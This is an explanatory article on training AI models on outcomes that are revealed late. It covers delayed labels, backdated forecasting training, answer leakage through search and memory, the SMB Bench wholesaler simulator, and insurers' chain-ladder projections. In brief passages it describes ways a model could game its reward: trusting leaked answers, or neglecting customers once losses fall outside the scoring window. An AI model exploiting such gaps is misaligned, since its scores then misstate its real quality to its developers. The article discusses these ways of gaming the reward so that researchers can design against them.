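# Training AI on outputs whose correctness is revealed only after long delays

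## Why late verdicts are a problem for training

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples of a task, each paired with a verdict, which is either the right answer or a rating of the model's own answer. For much of what AI systems produce, such as code that can be tested, the verdict comes within seconds. Financial, medical and strategic advice takes longer to judge. It can take months or years to learn whether a loan was sound or a takeover made sense, and the developer keeps training the model in the meantime. Researchers call this problem delayed feedback, delayed labels or verification latency. Insurers face a similar problem because they must close each year's books before all of that year's claims have come in.

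### How a model learns from verdicts

A *label* is the recorded verdict on an output that training uses, for example "this advice failed". In supervised learning, the plainest kind of training, the developer collects many inputs x with their labels y, and an algorithm adjusts the model f until its answers fit the labels as closely as possible on average. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, set out the theory behind this. What the developer wants is a small error on future cases, which nobody can compute. The average error on the n examples at hand stands in for it:

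R(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss penalizes a model for disagreeing with the label. Suppose a model estimates a 10 percent chance that a piece of advice will fail. Under the common logarithmic penalty, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the label is "success", and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if it is "failure". If the advice failed but is labeled "success", training lowers the estimated chance of failure when it should raise it.

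The stand-in is reliable only if two assumptions hold. The labels must be correct and, as Gomes and colleagues explain, the examples must come independently from one fixed distribution, so the training cases must resemble those the model will handle later.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the outputs itself, and a number called the reward replaces the label. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The model's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose outputs. Training keeps changing the policy, so a reward that arrives late is for an output that an earlier policy chose.

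The *delay* is the time between an output and the event that shows whether it was good. Gomes and colleagues set the delay to infinity for a label that never arrives.

### How long verdicts take

For 19 months, a borrower who will stop paying a consumer loan in month 20 can look just like one who will repay in full. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), which uses public loan records from the American company Lending Club, puts the wait for credit-scoring labels at 12 to 36 months, the time a loan takes to run its course. Fraud is discovered sooner, though estimates differ. The same paper gives 30 to 180 days, while *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives several days for card payments, perhaps because one counts the time until the customer complains and the other counts the time until the dispute ends.

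In medicine, a real benefit can take a long time to appear. *Exercise as a Disease-Modifying Therapy in Colon Cancer* (Shida, 2026) reviews the CHALLENGE trial, whose investigators randomly assigned 889 patients, after surgery and chemotherapy, to a three-year exercise programme or to health education. Disease-free survival, the share of patients alive with no recurrence and no new cancer, began to differ between the groups only after about a year. At five years it was 80.3 percent with the programme and 73.9 percent without it, and the exercise group also had better overall survival. Anyone who had judged the advice to start exercising by survival at six months would have seen almost no benefit.

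The evidence on business strategy is less clear-cut. *Goodwill impairment after M&A* (Potepa and Thomas, 2023) followed 893 large acquisitions for ten years each. A buyer usually pays more than the target's separate assets are worth and records the excess as goodwill. If the value later falls, the buyer must write the goodwill down, which is a rough public sign that the purchase disappointed. Buyers took write-downs on 222 of the acquisitions. Only 38 percent of the write-downs came within two years, and the most common year was the third. Part of this delay is in the reporting, because managers may wait until they know whether a slump is permanent. Potepa and Thomas also built a model to flag acquisitions due for a write-down. Of the 349 it flagged, 51 had one in the first flagged year and 117 had one by the third.

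Delays vary most in software. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues measured how long each defective code change went undiscovered in ten open-source projects. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days (about eleven and a half years), and the project medians from 15 to 416.5 days. These figures leave out defects still undiscovered when the data ended, and including those would probably raise them.

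### Difficulties that waiting does not cure

Pure delay has a cure, which is patience. Late verdicts tend to come with other troubles that patience leaves untouched.

One problem is noise, because good advice can turn out badly. The write-downs that Potepa and Thomas counted peak in 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis lowered both profits and share prices. A purchase that was reasonable given what was known in 2006 could still be recorded as a failure. That label would be final, but it would be a poor measure of how good the decision was.

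Then there are missing counterfactuals. A verdict covers what followed the advice, and nobody sees what would have followed different advice. Lending has the starkest form of this, since an applicant whom the lender rejects never gets the chance to repay or default. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, keep the two problems apart with a product of two factors. The label of case k is usable at time t if

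(k + Δₖ ≤ t) × Aₖ = 1

where Δₖ is the delay and Aₖ is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label and 0 otherwise. Waiting can turn the first factor from 0 to 1, but it does nothing to the second.

Even when every client's result is known, it may be impossible to interpret without a comparison group. Columbia Business School describes an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, half of whom got an AI business assistant over WhatsApp while the other half got training guides. The researchers surveyed them over roughly two and a half months. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. Subgroup analyses, which are weaker evidence, suggested that the assistant made weak performers do nearly 10 percent worse and may have helped strong performers gain over 15 percent. No single entrepreneur's accounts could have revealed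 either effect. The difference between weak and strong performers seems to have come from which advice they chose to follow.

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing one verdict among many steps. The CHALLENGE programme had an intensive phase, a consolidation phase and two years of maintenance. The trial is evidence for the programme as a whole, but a doctor cannot tell from the survival figures alone which phase produced the benefit. The same problem arises when an AI adviser exchanges forty messages with a client before the client signs a contract, and it would arise even if the verdict came the next morning.

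### Stale labels or wrong ones

Even if waiting would eventually settle every case, the developer still has to decide what to train on this month, when many of the recent cases are unfinished.

Statisticians call such a case *censored*, meaning we know only that the event had not happened when someone last checked. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, models this with an observation window W, where the learner sees a label only if its delay is no longer than W. Gaikwad points out that the absence of a label is informative, since a website visitor who has not bought anything by day 7 is less likely to buy at all. A censored case therefore provides some information, but less than a label does. The problem starts when someone records it as a success. It is then a *provisional negative*, a case recorded as having no event even though one may still happen. The advertising literature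 calls it a "fake negative".

In online advertising, a purchase may follow a click by days or weeks. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting choice for a model that updates continuously, which can learn from labels that are either fresh but incomplete or complete but stale. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) treats this trade-off between model freshness and label correctness as the field's central concern.

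Staleness does measurable harm. In the Lending Club data, the default rate varied between 13 and 27 percent from year to year, so a model fitted to one year's loans can be badly off for the next. *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) plots the performance of a defect predictor that was trained once, on the first tenth of a project's history, and then declined steadily. It also cites earlier work in which such models typically lost their predictive power after a year. With AI advice, the model changes as well as the world. If the developer has trained new versions in the meantime, a label that arrives after twelve months may concern a kind of mistake that the current model no longer makes, and it won't cover the new kinds.

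Labeling outputs too early also puts errors into the training data. Cabral and colleagues label a software change as clean if no defect has surfaced within 90 days, and relabel it if one turns up later. They defend 90 days as a compromise, since a longer wait gives more accurate labels but more out-of-date examples. In eight of their ten projects, the median delay in finding a defect was about 90 days or less, so roughly half or more of the defective changes were labeled correctly the first time. In the project with a median of 416.5 days, more than half of the defective changes first entered training labeled as clean.

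Late labels also make it harder to notice that a model is getting worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health classifier that steadily deteriorates, with an alarm that goes off when its precision falls by more than 5 percent. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, several steps later when they were a week late, and never when they were a month late. The last result was nearly inevitable, because the simulation covered only about 33 days and few labels could arrive before it ended. But a developer who ships a new version every month or two is in a similar position, since many of the labels for each version would arrive after it had been replaced.

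### Four cohorts of advice

In an invented example that later sections also use, an AI adviser gives 1,000 pieces of advice in each quarter of a year while its developer keeps training it. The advice from one quarter forms a *cohort*, a group of outputs from the same period whose results the developer tracks together. For simplicity, suppose the adviser gives each quarter's advice on the first day of the quarter. A piece of advice can fail at any time in its first twelve months, and if it hasn't failed by then, it counts as a success. After twelve months the result can no longer change, so it is the *final outcome*, which insurers call the ultimate. A cohort's *maturity* is its age, which determines how much of its final outcome is already visible.

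At the end of December the developer has these cumulative counts of known failures:

| Cohort (1,000 pieces each) | At 3 months | At 6 months | At 9 months | At 12 months (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Q2 | 44 | 77 | 99 | not yet known |
| Q3 | 48 | 84 | not yet known | not yet known |
| Q4 | 60 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

The first column shows that after three months the four cohorts had 40, 44, 48 and 60 failures, so Q4 is the worst, with 50% more than Q1. The latest counts for each cohort are 100, 99, 84 and 60, which make the adviser seem to get better every quarter and Q4 look like the best cohort by a wide margin. This is because Q1 has had twelve months in which to fail and Q4 has had only three.

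Training on the latest counts would build this mistake into the model. Of the 4,000 pieces of advice, 343 have failed so far. If the developer records the other 3,657 as successes, only the 900 from Q1 are certain, and the remaining 2,757 could still fail. At three months, Q1 had 40 known failures and 960 apparent successes, 60 of which later failed. A model fitted to those labels would have learned a failure rate of 4 percent instead of the true 10 percent, and would have treated most of the bad advice as good. Worse, training on such labels favours advice that fails late over advice that fails early, regardless of which fails more often.

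Using only confirmed labels does not help, because a failure can appear in the first week, while a success takes the full year to confirm. All 60 confirmed labels in Q4 are therefore failures. The developer could instead wait for whole cohorts to finish. The labels would then be correct, but only Q1 would be available, which is a quarter of the data and comes from the oldest policy.

The Q1 data also illustrate Gaikwad's point about silence. About 6 percent of the 960 pieces that had survived three months went on to fail, compared with about 1 percent of the 910 that had survived nine months. A method that treats both groups alike, whether as successes or as missing data, ignores this difference.

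The developer has five main options. The simplest is to train only on finished cases, real or simulated. Insurers project each unfinished cohort to its final total using development factors, the ratios by which a cohort's total grows from one age to the next. Survival analysis and delayed-label learning model the delay itself to estimate how much can be inferred from the lack of an outcome so far in each unfinished case. Others replace the late outcome with a surrogate, an early measurement that they expect to predict it. Some would judge the advice when the model gives it, based on its reasoning and the evidence available that day.

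## Training only on finished cases, real or simulated

The most cautious rule for a developer is to train only on outputs whose outcomes are final. At the end of December, that leaves just the Q1 cohort, but the developer doesn't have to rely on a theory of how failures arrive over time, which could be wrong.

### The case for real consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for learning from outcomes. Much of the training of today's language models relies on experts' ratings of answers. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", because the experts rate an answer before seeing its consequences. They argue that this limits how good the model can become. If a strategy works but experts underrate it, the model gets a low reward for proposing it and learns not to. For example, experts 300 years ago would have rewarded Newtonian answers to every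 problem in physics, so training on their ratings would not have led a model to quantum mechanics.

Silver and Sutton instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from measuring what happens in the world. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. The argument applies well to advice whose results take a long time to appear, since a recommendation that a panel of experts considers timid may leave clients better off a year later.

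Silver and Sutton argue for training on outcomes rather than opinions, but they don't propose waiting for every case to finish. They expect new methods for estimating long-run value from "as yet incomplete sequences", and some of their grounded signals, such as heart rate, arrive long before the result the patient cares about. They mention the slowness of real consequences mainly as a possible safety benefit. Drug trials take time however clever the designer, and such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

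A developer who trains only on finished cases needs a faster way to get them than waiting for current cases to end. Many past cases already have known outcomes, and simulators can generate more.

### Old questions with known answers

The outcome of a court case decided in March 2025 is already known. If a model is given only information that was available in February 2025, a developer can ask it to forecast the ruling and score the answer immediately. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea.

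Each example starts with a date t. The researchers use news articles published by t to generate a yes-or-no question that later events should settle. The model in training, the predictor, sees only material published by t. A second language model, the resolver, reads later news and determines whether the event happened. Training never changes the resolver, and the resolver never sees the forecasts, so the predictor cannot earn reward by influencing its answer. The researchers discard questions that the resolver cannot settle with high confidence.

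The predictor reasons in text and ends with a probability p. Its reward is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithmic penalty with its sign reversed:

reward = y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose one forecast gives a takeover a 95 percent chance of closing by June and another gives it 60 percent. If the deal collapses, the first forecast receives a reward of ln 0.05, or −3.00, and the second receives ln 0.40, or −0.92. If the deal closes, they receive −0.05 and −0.51. The 95 percent forecast therefore scores 0.46 higher than the other if the deal closes and 2.08 lower if it collapses, so it does better on average only if the true chance of closing is above about 82 percent. Statisticians call this kind of rule strictly proper, meaning that the expected reward is highest only when the forecast equals the true probability.

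One reward on its own is hard to interpret, because a poor score may only mean that the question was hard. Turtel and colleagues therefore have the model answer each question four times and compare each reward with the average of the four, a technique called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For the collapsed takeover, four attempts might look like this:

| Forecast that the deal closes | Reward | Reward minus group average (−1.47) |
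|---|---|---|
| 95% | −3.00 | −1.53 |
| 80% | −1.61 | −0.14 |
| 60% | −0.92 | +0.55 |
| 30% | −0.36 | +1.11 |

Training makes the reasoning behind the last two forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the first two less likely. Because all four attempts had the same information about the same event, the difficulty of the question largely cancels out. Luck still affects the result, since the 30 percent forecast may have been a bad one that scored well by chance, and only a large number of questions can correct for that.

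Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 more questions made in the same way and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All test forecasts were dated February 2025 or later. After training, the model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Its expected calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model seven times as large, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

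These gains are large, but the original model was hardly better than answering 50 percent to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data, although they have released the data and the model for others to check.

The questions took days to several weeks to resolve, which is much shorter than the delays in most professional advice. The method doesn't rule out longer delays, but they require a starting model with older knowledge. Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, because otherwise the model might remember the answer. With twelve-month advice, both the advice and its outcome should fall after the cutoff, so the developer has to start from a model whose knowledge is at least a year old.

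### Getting more from each outcome

Several groups have trained forecasters in similar ways. An early version of *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score to reward a model with 14 billion parameters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, probably because the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions drawn from news. A reward that combined the Brier score with a point for the right answer produced more correct answers than the Brier score alone, without worsening the Brier score.

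The choice of scoring rule matters more than theory suggests. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of the same model trained under five strictly proper rules, on questions 7 to 90 days ahead. All five rules give the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but the resulting models differed. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

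Of the later studies, *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful for slow outcomes. Its model forecasts each event on several dates before it resolves, using the news available by each date, and the researchers score every forecast against the final outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On questions with several possible answers, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731. Training on one date per event lowered the score to 0.668, and training on several dates lowered it to 0.626. The scale for such questions runs from 0 to 2, so these scores are not comparable with those above. The benefit of using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead, at 0.072, and smallest for those made within three days of the outcome, at 0.017.

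The developer in the advice example could do the same with Q1, asking on the first day how likely each piece of advice is to fail, and asking again at three, six and nine months about the pieces that had not yet failed. That gives 1,000 + 960 + 930 + 910 = 3,800 forecasts to score. These are scored against only 1,000 outcomes, so they contain less information than 3,800 separate cases would.

Ye and colleagues also found a problem with the usual form of group-relative training, which divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If outcome k has true probability qₖ and its rewards have spread σₖ, they prove that in large groups the update moves the forecast toward a probability proportional to qₖ/σₖ instead of qₖ. Suppose a piece of advice has a 10 percent chance of failing, and half the model's forecasts are 5 percent and half are 20 percent.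 The rewards are −3.00 and −1.61 if the advice fails, and −0.05 and −0.22 if it succeeds. Dividing by the spread shrinks the effect of a failure about eight times as much as that of a success, so the training target falls from 10 percent to about 1.4 percent. In the experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but left the share of correct top answers about the same, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. Turtel and colleagues avoid it by subtracting the average without dividing.

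It is unclear how well such training carries over to real decisions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), notes that nobody had used live money or expert tournaments to test a forecaster trained on tens of thousands of news questions. The survey also describes FutureWorld, a system that forecasts open questions and collects its reward once they resolve. This removes the need to backdate, but training must again wait for the outcomes.

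### When the answer leaks into the question

Backdated training works only if the model does not already have the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this is to ensure, even when nobody reveals the answer directly. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher gives a model the question in 2025 as one with a known answer, the answer must be no. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early in this way, and at least 10 percent of those in another were trivial for the same reason.

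Q4's settled labels, which are all failures, have the same flaw. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by now. For advice, this means waiting until the whole cohort has finished before using any of its cases, even those whose results are already known.

Search engines are a more obvious source of leaks. Many researchers let a model search the web with a filter that should exclude pages from after the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 resolved questions. With Google's filter, 71 percent of the questions returned at least one page with major later information, and 41 percent returned a page that gave away the answer. With DuckDuckGo's, the figures were 81 and 55 percent. Later information gets through because publishers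 update old pages without changing the date, sidebars on old articles show new headlines, and some pages carry the wrong date. A page can also give away the answer by omission. For example, if a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, a model can infer that none had begun by 2024.

On 93 questions with such leaks, a model that read only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as with no pages at all. When it read pages with strong leaks, it scored 0.11. A developer who saw only the second score would think the model was an excellent forecaster.

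Filtering helps, but small error rates add up. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a filter that caught 320 of 341 leaking search results but also discarded 577 clean ones. Only 1.5 percent of the results that got through were leaks. But because each forecast draws on many results, a later check flagged at least one leak in 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

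The model's memory is another source of leaked outcomes. Some researchers tell the model to ignore whatever it knows from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this with real ignorance and finds that it is no substitute. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says one reason is that language models cannot reliably tell when they learned something. Instead, it proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and rebuilding the forecast from those that pass.

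Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a model's forecasting score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that if a leak pulls a forecast a fraction w of the way toward the truth, the squared error falls by a share of w(2 − w). If a forecast made without the leak gave a 30 percent chance to an event that then happened, its squared error would be 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65 percent, cuts the error to about 0.12, which is three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The effect is largest for surprising outcomes, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to learn from.

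Zhang and Stadie also show that a popular check for leaks does not work. The check compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, on the theory that a model with leaked answers will score higher on the earlier events. Four of five leading models failed a version of this check even though every question had resolved after their cutoffs, so they could not have memorized the answers. They did better on the earlier questions because they legitimately knew more about that period. To measure leakage, a developer needs outside information, such as the scores of a comparable model known to have no leaked answers.

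Leaks probably do more damage in training than in testing, where they make the model look more skilled than it is. In training, they reward the model for spotting and trusting leaks, a habit that is useless when the future is unknown. Training can also create leaks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that has learned who won an election has a large clue about who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date does not solve this, because the model then always knows about events up to shortly before each question and practices only short-range forecasts, which is the wrong practice for giving advice whose results take twelve months to appear.

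*Future-as-Label* avoids several of these problems. Its questions come from material published before the forecast date, and the model reads a fixed archive rather than live search results. The untrained model read the same kind of material and scored close to 0.25, which suggests that the articles revealed little about the outcomes. But the archive relies on publishers' dates, which can be wrong. Also, the last training forecasts date from late January 2025 and could take weeks to resolve, so training may have included some events from February, when the test forecasts begin.

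### A simulated wholesaler

A simulator avoids the problem of old answers because its outcomes don't exist until someone runs it. It also shortens the wait, since three simulated months take only as long as the computation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a simulator called SMB Bench, in which a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler every morning for 90 simulated days.

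Several costs in the simulator are late or hidden. When shelves are empty, walk-in customers leave without any record of what they would have bought. Restaurants that receive less than they ordered cut their orders over the following weeks. The model can switch on cover, which automatically buys missing goods at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, but this uses up cash it will need later. Each of six businesses comes in three versions that look identical on the first morning: a normal one, one in which restaurants react to short deliveries, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

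Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs of 16 models. Their baseline, a fixed rule that orders enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer, made an average of $6,412 per quarter. Only three models beat it: Claude Fable 5.2 by $863, Gemini 4 Carbon by $1,291 and GPT-6 Astra by $1,337. A script based on the practices of experienced wholesalers made $10,795.

When the models noticed a delayed effect, they often did not act on it. Restaurants reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. The models wrote down the connection in 69 of those quarters and protected all their restaurant customers within three days in only 12. This supports rewarding final results, because a model then gets no reward for a correct diagnosis until it acts on it.

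The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, using the simulator's ability to restore any earlier morning exactly, which is impossible with real cases. They restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 of a run by a leading model and had their own model play the rest of the quarter four times. All four continuations and the original run had the same history and the same random events to come, so any difference in profit came from the buyers' decisions. This lets the developer see what would have happened under different choices.

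The reward was a single bit. A continuation scored 1 if it finished without a technical failure and made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. With R for this score and R̄ for the average over the four continuations, the weight in training was

(R − R̄) / R̄

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one of the four succeeds, R̄ is 0.25, so the winner gets a weight of +3 and the others −1. If all succeed or all fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that morning. This happened in 8 of 16 groups.

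Rewards in dollars, which take the size of the profit into account, worked badly. A run that crashed because of a malformed command counted as a loss of about $65,000, so any continuation that merely survived looked excellent by comparison, even one that trailed the original run by more than $3,000. From the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100 to 69 percent under dollar rewards, compared with 94 percent under the one-bit reward. The two versions also differed in other details, so the one-bit reward may not explain the whole difference.

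Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried a faster reward that scored each onion order on the morning the model placed it. The scores rose but 90-day profit fell, because each order shares trucks, storage and cash with the rest of the business. This is good evidence for scoring the complete result.

For the final test, the researchers used a business that they had kept out of training and gave the trained and untrained models the same instructions. Over 12 quarters each, the trained model switched off customer protection an average of 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter, compared with three. The trained model still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained one. This gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about $700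 to a gain of about $3,700. Training clearly made the model more consistent, but it is uncertain whether it made the model a better buyer. Because the trained model protected its customers without holding enough stock, it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190.

### What finished cases leave out

*Future-as-Label* describes the events it uses as "independent of the model". The takeover collapses whatever anyone predicted, so a single outcome can score any number of forecasts, including those of models that did not exist at the time. Advice, however, changes what happens. Suppose one of the 100 failures in Q1 was a recommendation to buy a competitor. If the current model would advise against the purchase, the developer cannot look up what would have happened without it. The Q1 results can train a model to predict whether advice like Q1's will fail,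 but they do not directly score a new adviser that recommends something else.

Simulators do not have this limitation, and some researchers use them to show a judge the likely consequences of advice before anyone follows it. But a simulator contains only the delayed effects that its designers put in. In SMB Bench, restaurants cut their orders by two thirds after three weeks of deliveries that are 10 percent short, because Bansal and colleagues wrote that rule. They based walk-in demand on public retail data and consulted wholesalers, but they also kept only 18 of 42 candidate tasks, choosing effects large enough to matter. A model trained there gets better at handling those effects, but if real customers respond to shortages by warning other restaurants, it has had no practice with that. Testing it on the held-out business would not reveal this gap, because that business is a new shop in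 the same simulation. Silver and Sutton similarly write that earlier programs mastered Go and StarCraft in simulation but did not extend to open-ended problems with less clearly defined rewards.

Real cases include every delayed effect, but they reflect older conditions. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), which examines economic forecasts by language models, cautions that past accuracy may be a poor guide to future quality even without leaks. In the advice example, the developer's only finished cohort at the end of December dates from 1 January. No other cohort will finish until the end of March, when Q1's advice will be fifteen months old.

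Until then, a model trained on finished cases will reflect a failure rate of 10 percent. The developer already has reason to doubt that rate, because Q2 has 99 failures with three months to go, and Q4 has 60, compared with 40 for Q1 at the same age. A strict rule against unfinished cases requires the developer to ignore this evidence.

Even SMB Bench does not follow such a rule completely. A buyer could raise its quarter-end profit by neglecting customers in the final weeks, since most of the lost orders would fall after the quarter ended. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues subtract an estimate of the business that those customers are likely to withhold over the next 28 days, so the result depends partly on losses that have not happened yet.

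## Projecting unfinished results: the insurers' methods

An insurer could not keep to such a rule, because its claims can take decades to settle. A company may not know its losses on workers' compensation policies written in 2024 until 2034, 2044 or later (Haines, Goold and Shoun, 2025, *A Bayesian workflow for securitizing casualty insurance risk*). It cannot legally wait that long, because the New York insurance statute, quoted in *The Actuary and IBNR* (Bornhuetter and Ferguson, 1972), requires every insurer to hold reserves for losses that have already happened, "whether reported or unreported". IBNR stands for "incurred but not reported". Many companies used the term only for claims that nobody had filed yet, but Bornhuetter and Ferguson argue that it should also cover later growth in the cost of claims already on file.

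*A new perspective from a Dirichlet model for forecasting outstanding liabilities* (Sriram and Shi, 2019) describes the claims reserve as the largest liability on an insurer's balance sheet and cites earlier research that named inadequate reserves as the leading contributor to insurers' failures. Insurers also need reserve estimates to set prices. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Loss and Loss Adjustment Expense* (1979) says that such liabilities "are not subject to precise valuation". But leaving them out would amount to valuing them at zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

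Bornhuetter and Ferguson also show why an insurer should follow each year's claims separately. A common shortcut took last year's late claims as a share of premiums and applied that share to this year's premiums. In their example, late claims rise from $1 million on premiums of $10 million to $1.5 million on premiums of $13 million, so the shortcut gives a reserve of $1.95 million on the next year's $16.9 million. But premium growth explains only $300,000 of the $500,000 rise. If the other $200,000 came from policies between their third and fourth yearly reports, every younger year will produce similar late claims at that age, and because the younger years are larger, the reserve should be $3.04 million. A developer who sees unexpected late failures in an old cohort of advice has the same reason to raise the estimate for all newer cohorts.

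### The chain ladder

The most widely used projection method, the chain ladder, assumes that unfinished cohorts will grow in the same proportions as older ones did. Actuaries used it for decades as a calculation procedure before *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) set out its statistical assumptions.

Let Cₖ be a cohort's cumulative count of failures at age k, where ages 1 to 4 stand for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The main assumption is that for each age there is a *development factor* fₖ, the same for every cohort, such that

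E(Cₖ₊₁ | C₁, …, Cₖ) = fₖ × Cₖ

Mack also assumes that cohorts are independent of one another, and that the variance of the next count is proportional to the current one:

Var(Cₖ₊₁ | C₁, …, Cₖ) = σₖ² × Cₖ

To estimate a factor, the actuary adds up one column of the table and divides by the total of the column before it, using only cohorts that have reached both ages. For the four cohorts of advice this gives:

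- from 3 to 6 months: (70 + 77 + 84) / (40 + 44 + 48) = 231 / 132 = 1.75
- from 6 to 9 months: (90 + 99) / (70 + 77) = 189 / 147 = 1.286
- from 9 to 12 months: 100 / 90 = 1.111

Dividing totals gives the same result as averaging the cohorts' growth ratios, with each ratio weighted by its starting count. This is the best weighting if the variance assumption holds, because ratios based on larger counts are then less noisy.

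Under the main assumption, a quarter's projected total is its current count multiplied by the growth factor for each remaining step. Q2 has one step left, so its projected total is 99 × 1.111 = 110. Q3 has two, which gives 84 × 1.286 × 1.111 = 120. Q4 has three, so its 60 failures are multiplied by 1.75 × 1.286 × 1.111 = 2.5, which gives 150.

Mack proves that the product of the estimated factors is unbiased, even though neighbouring factors share data. For example, the 70 and 77 failures at six months appear in both the first factor and the second. Once the counts up to six months are known, the first factor is fixed, and the second still averages out to its true value, whatever the first is. The estimated factors are therefore uncorrelated, and their product averages out to the product of the true factors.

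*From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) describes another way to get the same answer, by projecting straight to the final total. The older cohorts have final or projected totals of 100, 110 and 120, and they had 40, 44 and 48 failures at three months. Dividing the sum of the totals, 330, by the sum of the three-month counts, 132, gives 2.5 again. The inverse of this number is the *developed share* F, the fraction of the final total normally visible at a given age. It is 0.4 at three months, 0.7 at six and 0.9 at nine.

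The projected failure rates for the four quarters are 10, 11, 12 and 15 percent. The adviser has been getting worse, although it appeared to be improving in the latest counts.

*Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) points out that this simple arithmetic relies on substantial assumptions. In the advice example, the main one means that because Q4 had 50 percent more failures than Q1 in its first three months, it should have 50 percent more in every later quarter too. This ignores the possibility that Q4's bad advice has only failed sooner. The method also assumes that cohorts are independent, which can be false. Mack's example is a change in how the company handles claims, which affects every cohort in the same calendar year. A market crash in November would do the same to financial advice, and the method would count part of the damage as normal ageing.

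### One failure more or less

The Q4 projection of 150 failures is based on 60 early failures. One more in the first three months, even by chance, would have raised it by 2.5, to 152.5. *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (Avanzi, Lavender and colleagues, 2022) derives the general formula, in which an extra claim in an unfinished cohort raises the estimate of claims still to come by the product of the remaining factors, minus one. For Q4 that is 1.5, and the extra failure itself brings the total increase to 2.5.

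Other counts in the table also affect the projections, sometimes in unexpected directions. The last factor depends on Q1 alone, so one more failure in Q1's final three months would raise the projection for Q4 by about 1.5. An extra failure in Q1's first three months would instead lower it by about 0.9, because early counts would then seem to make up a larger share of the final total. Avanzi and colleagues find that claims in the corners of the table can shift the results most.

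Real cohorts can be much less developed than Q4. One of Mack's two examples uses mortgage guarantee claims, which emerge slowly. The factors for the youngest year multiply to about 127, so less than 1 percent of the expected total was visible. The standard error of the amount still to come for that year was 133 percent of the estimate, which makes the projection little better than a guess. For all years together, the standard error was 26 percent.

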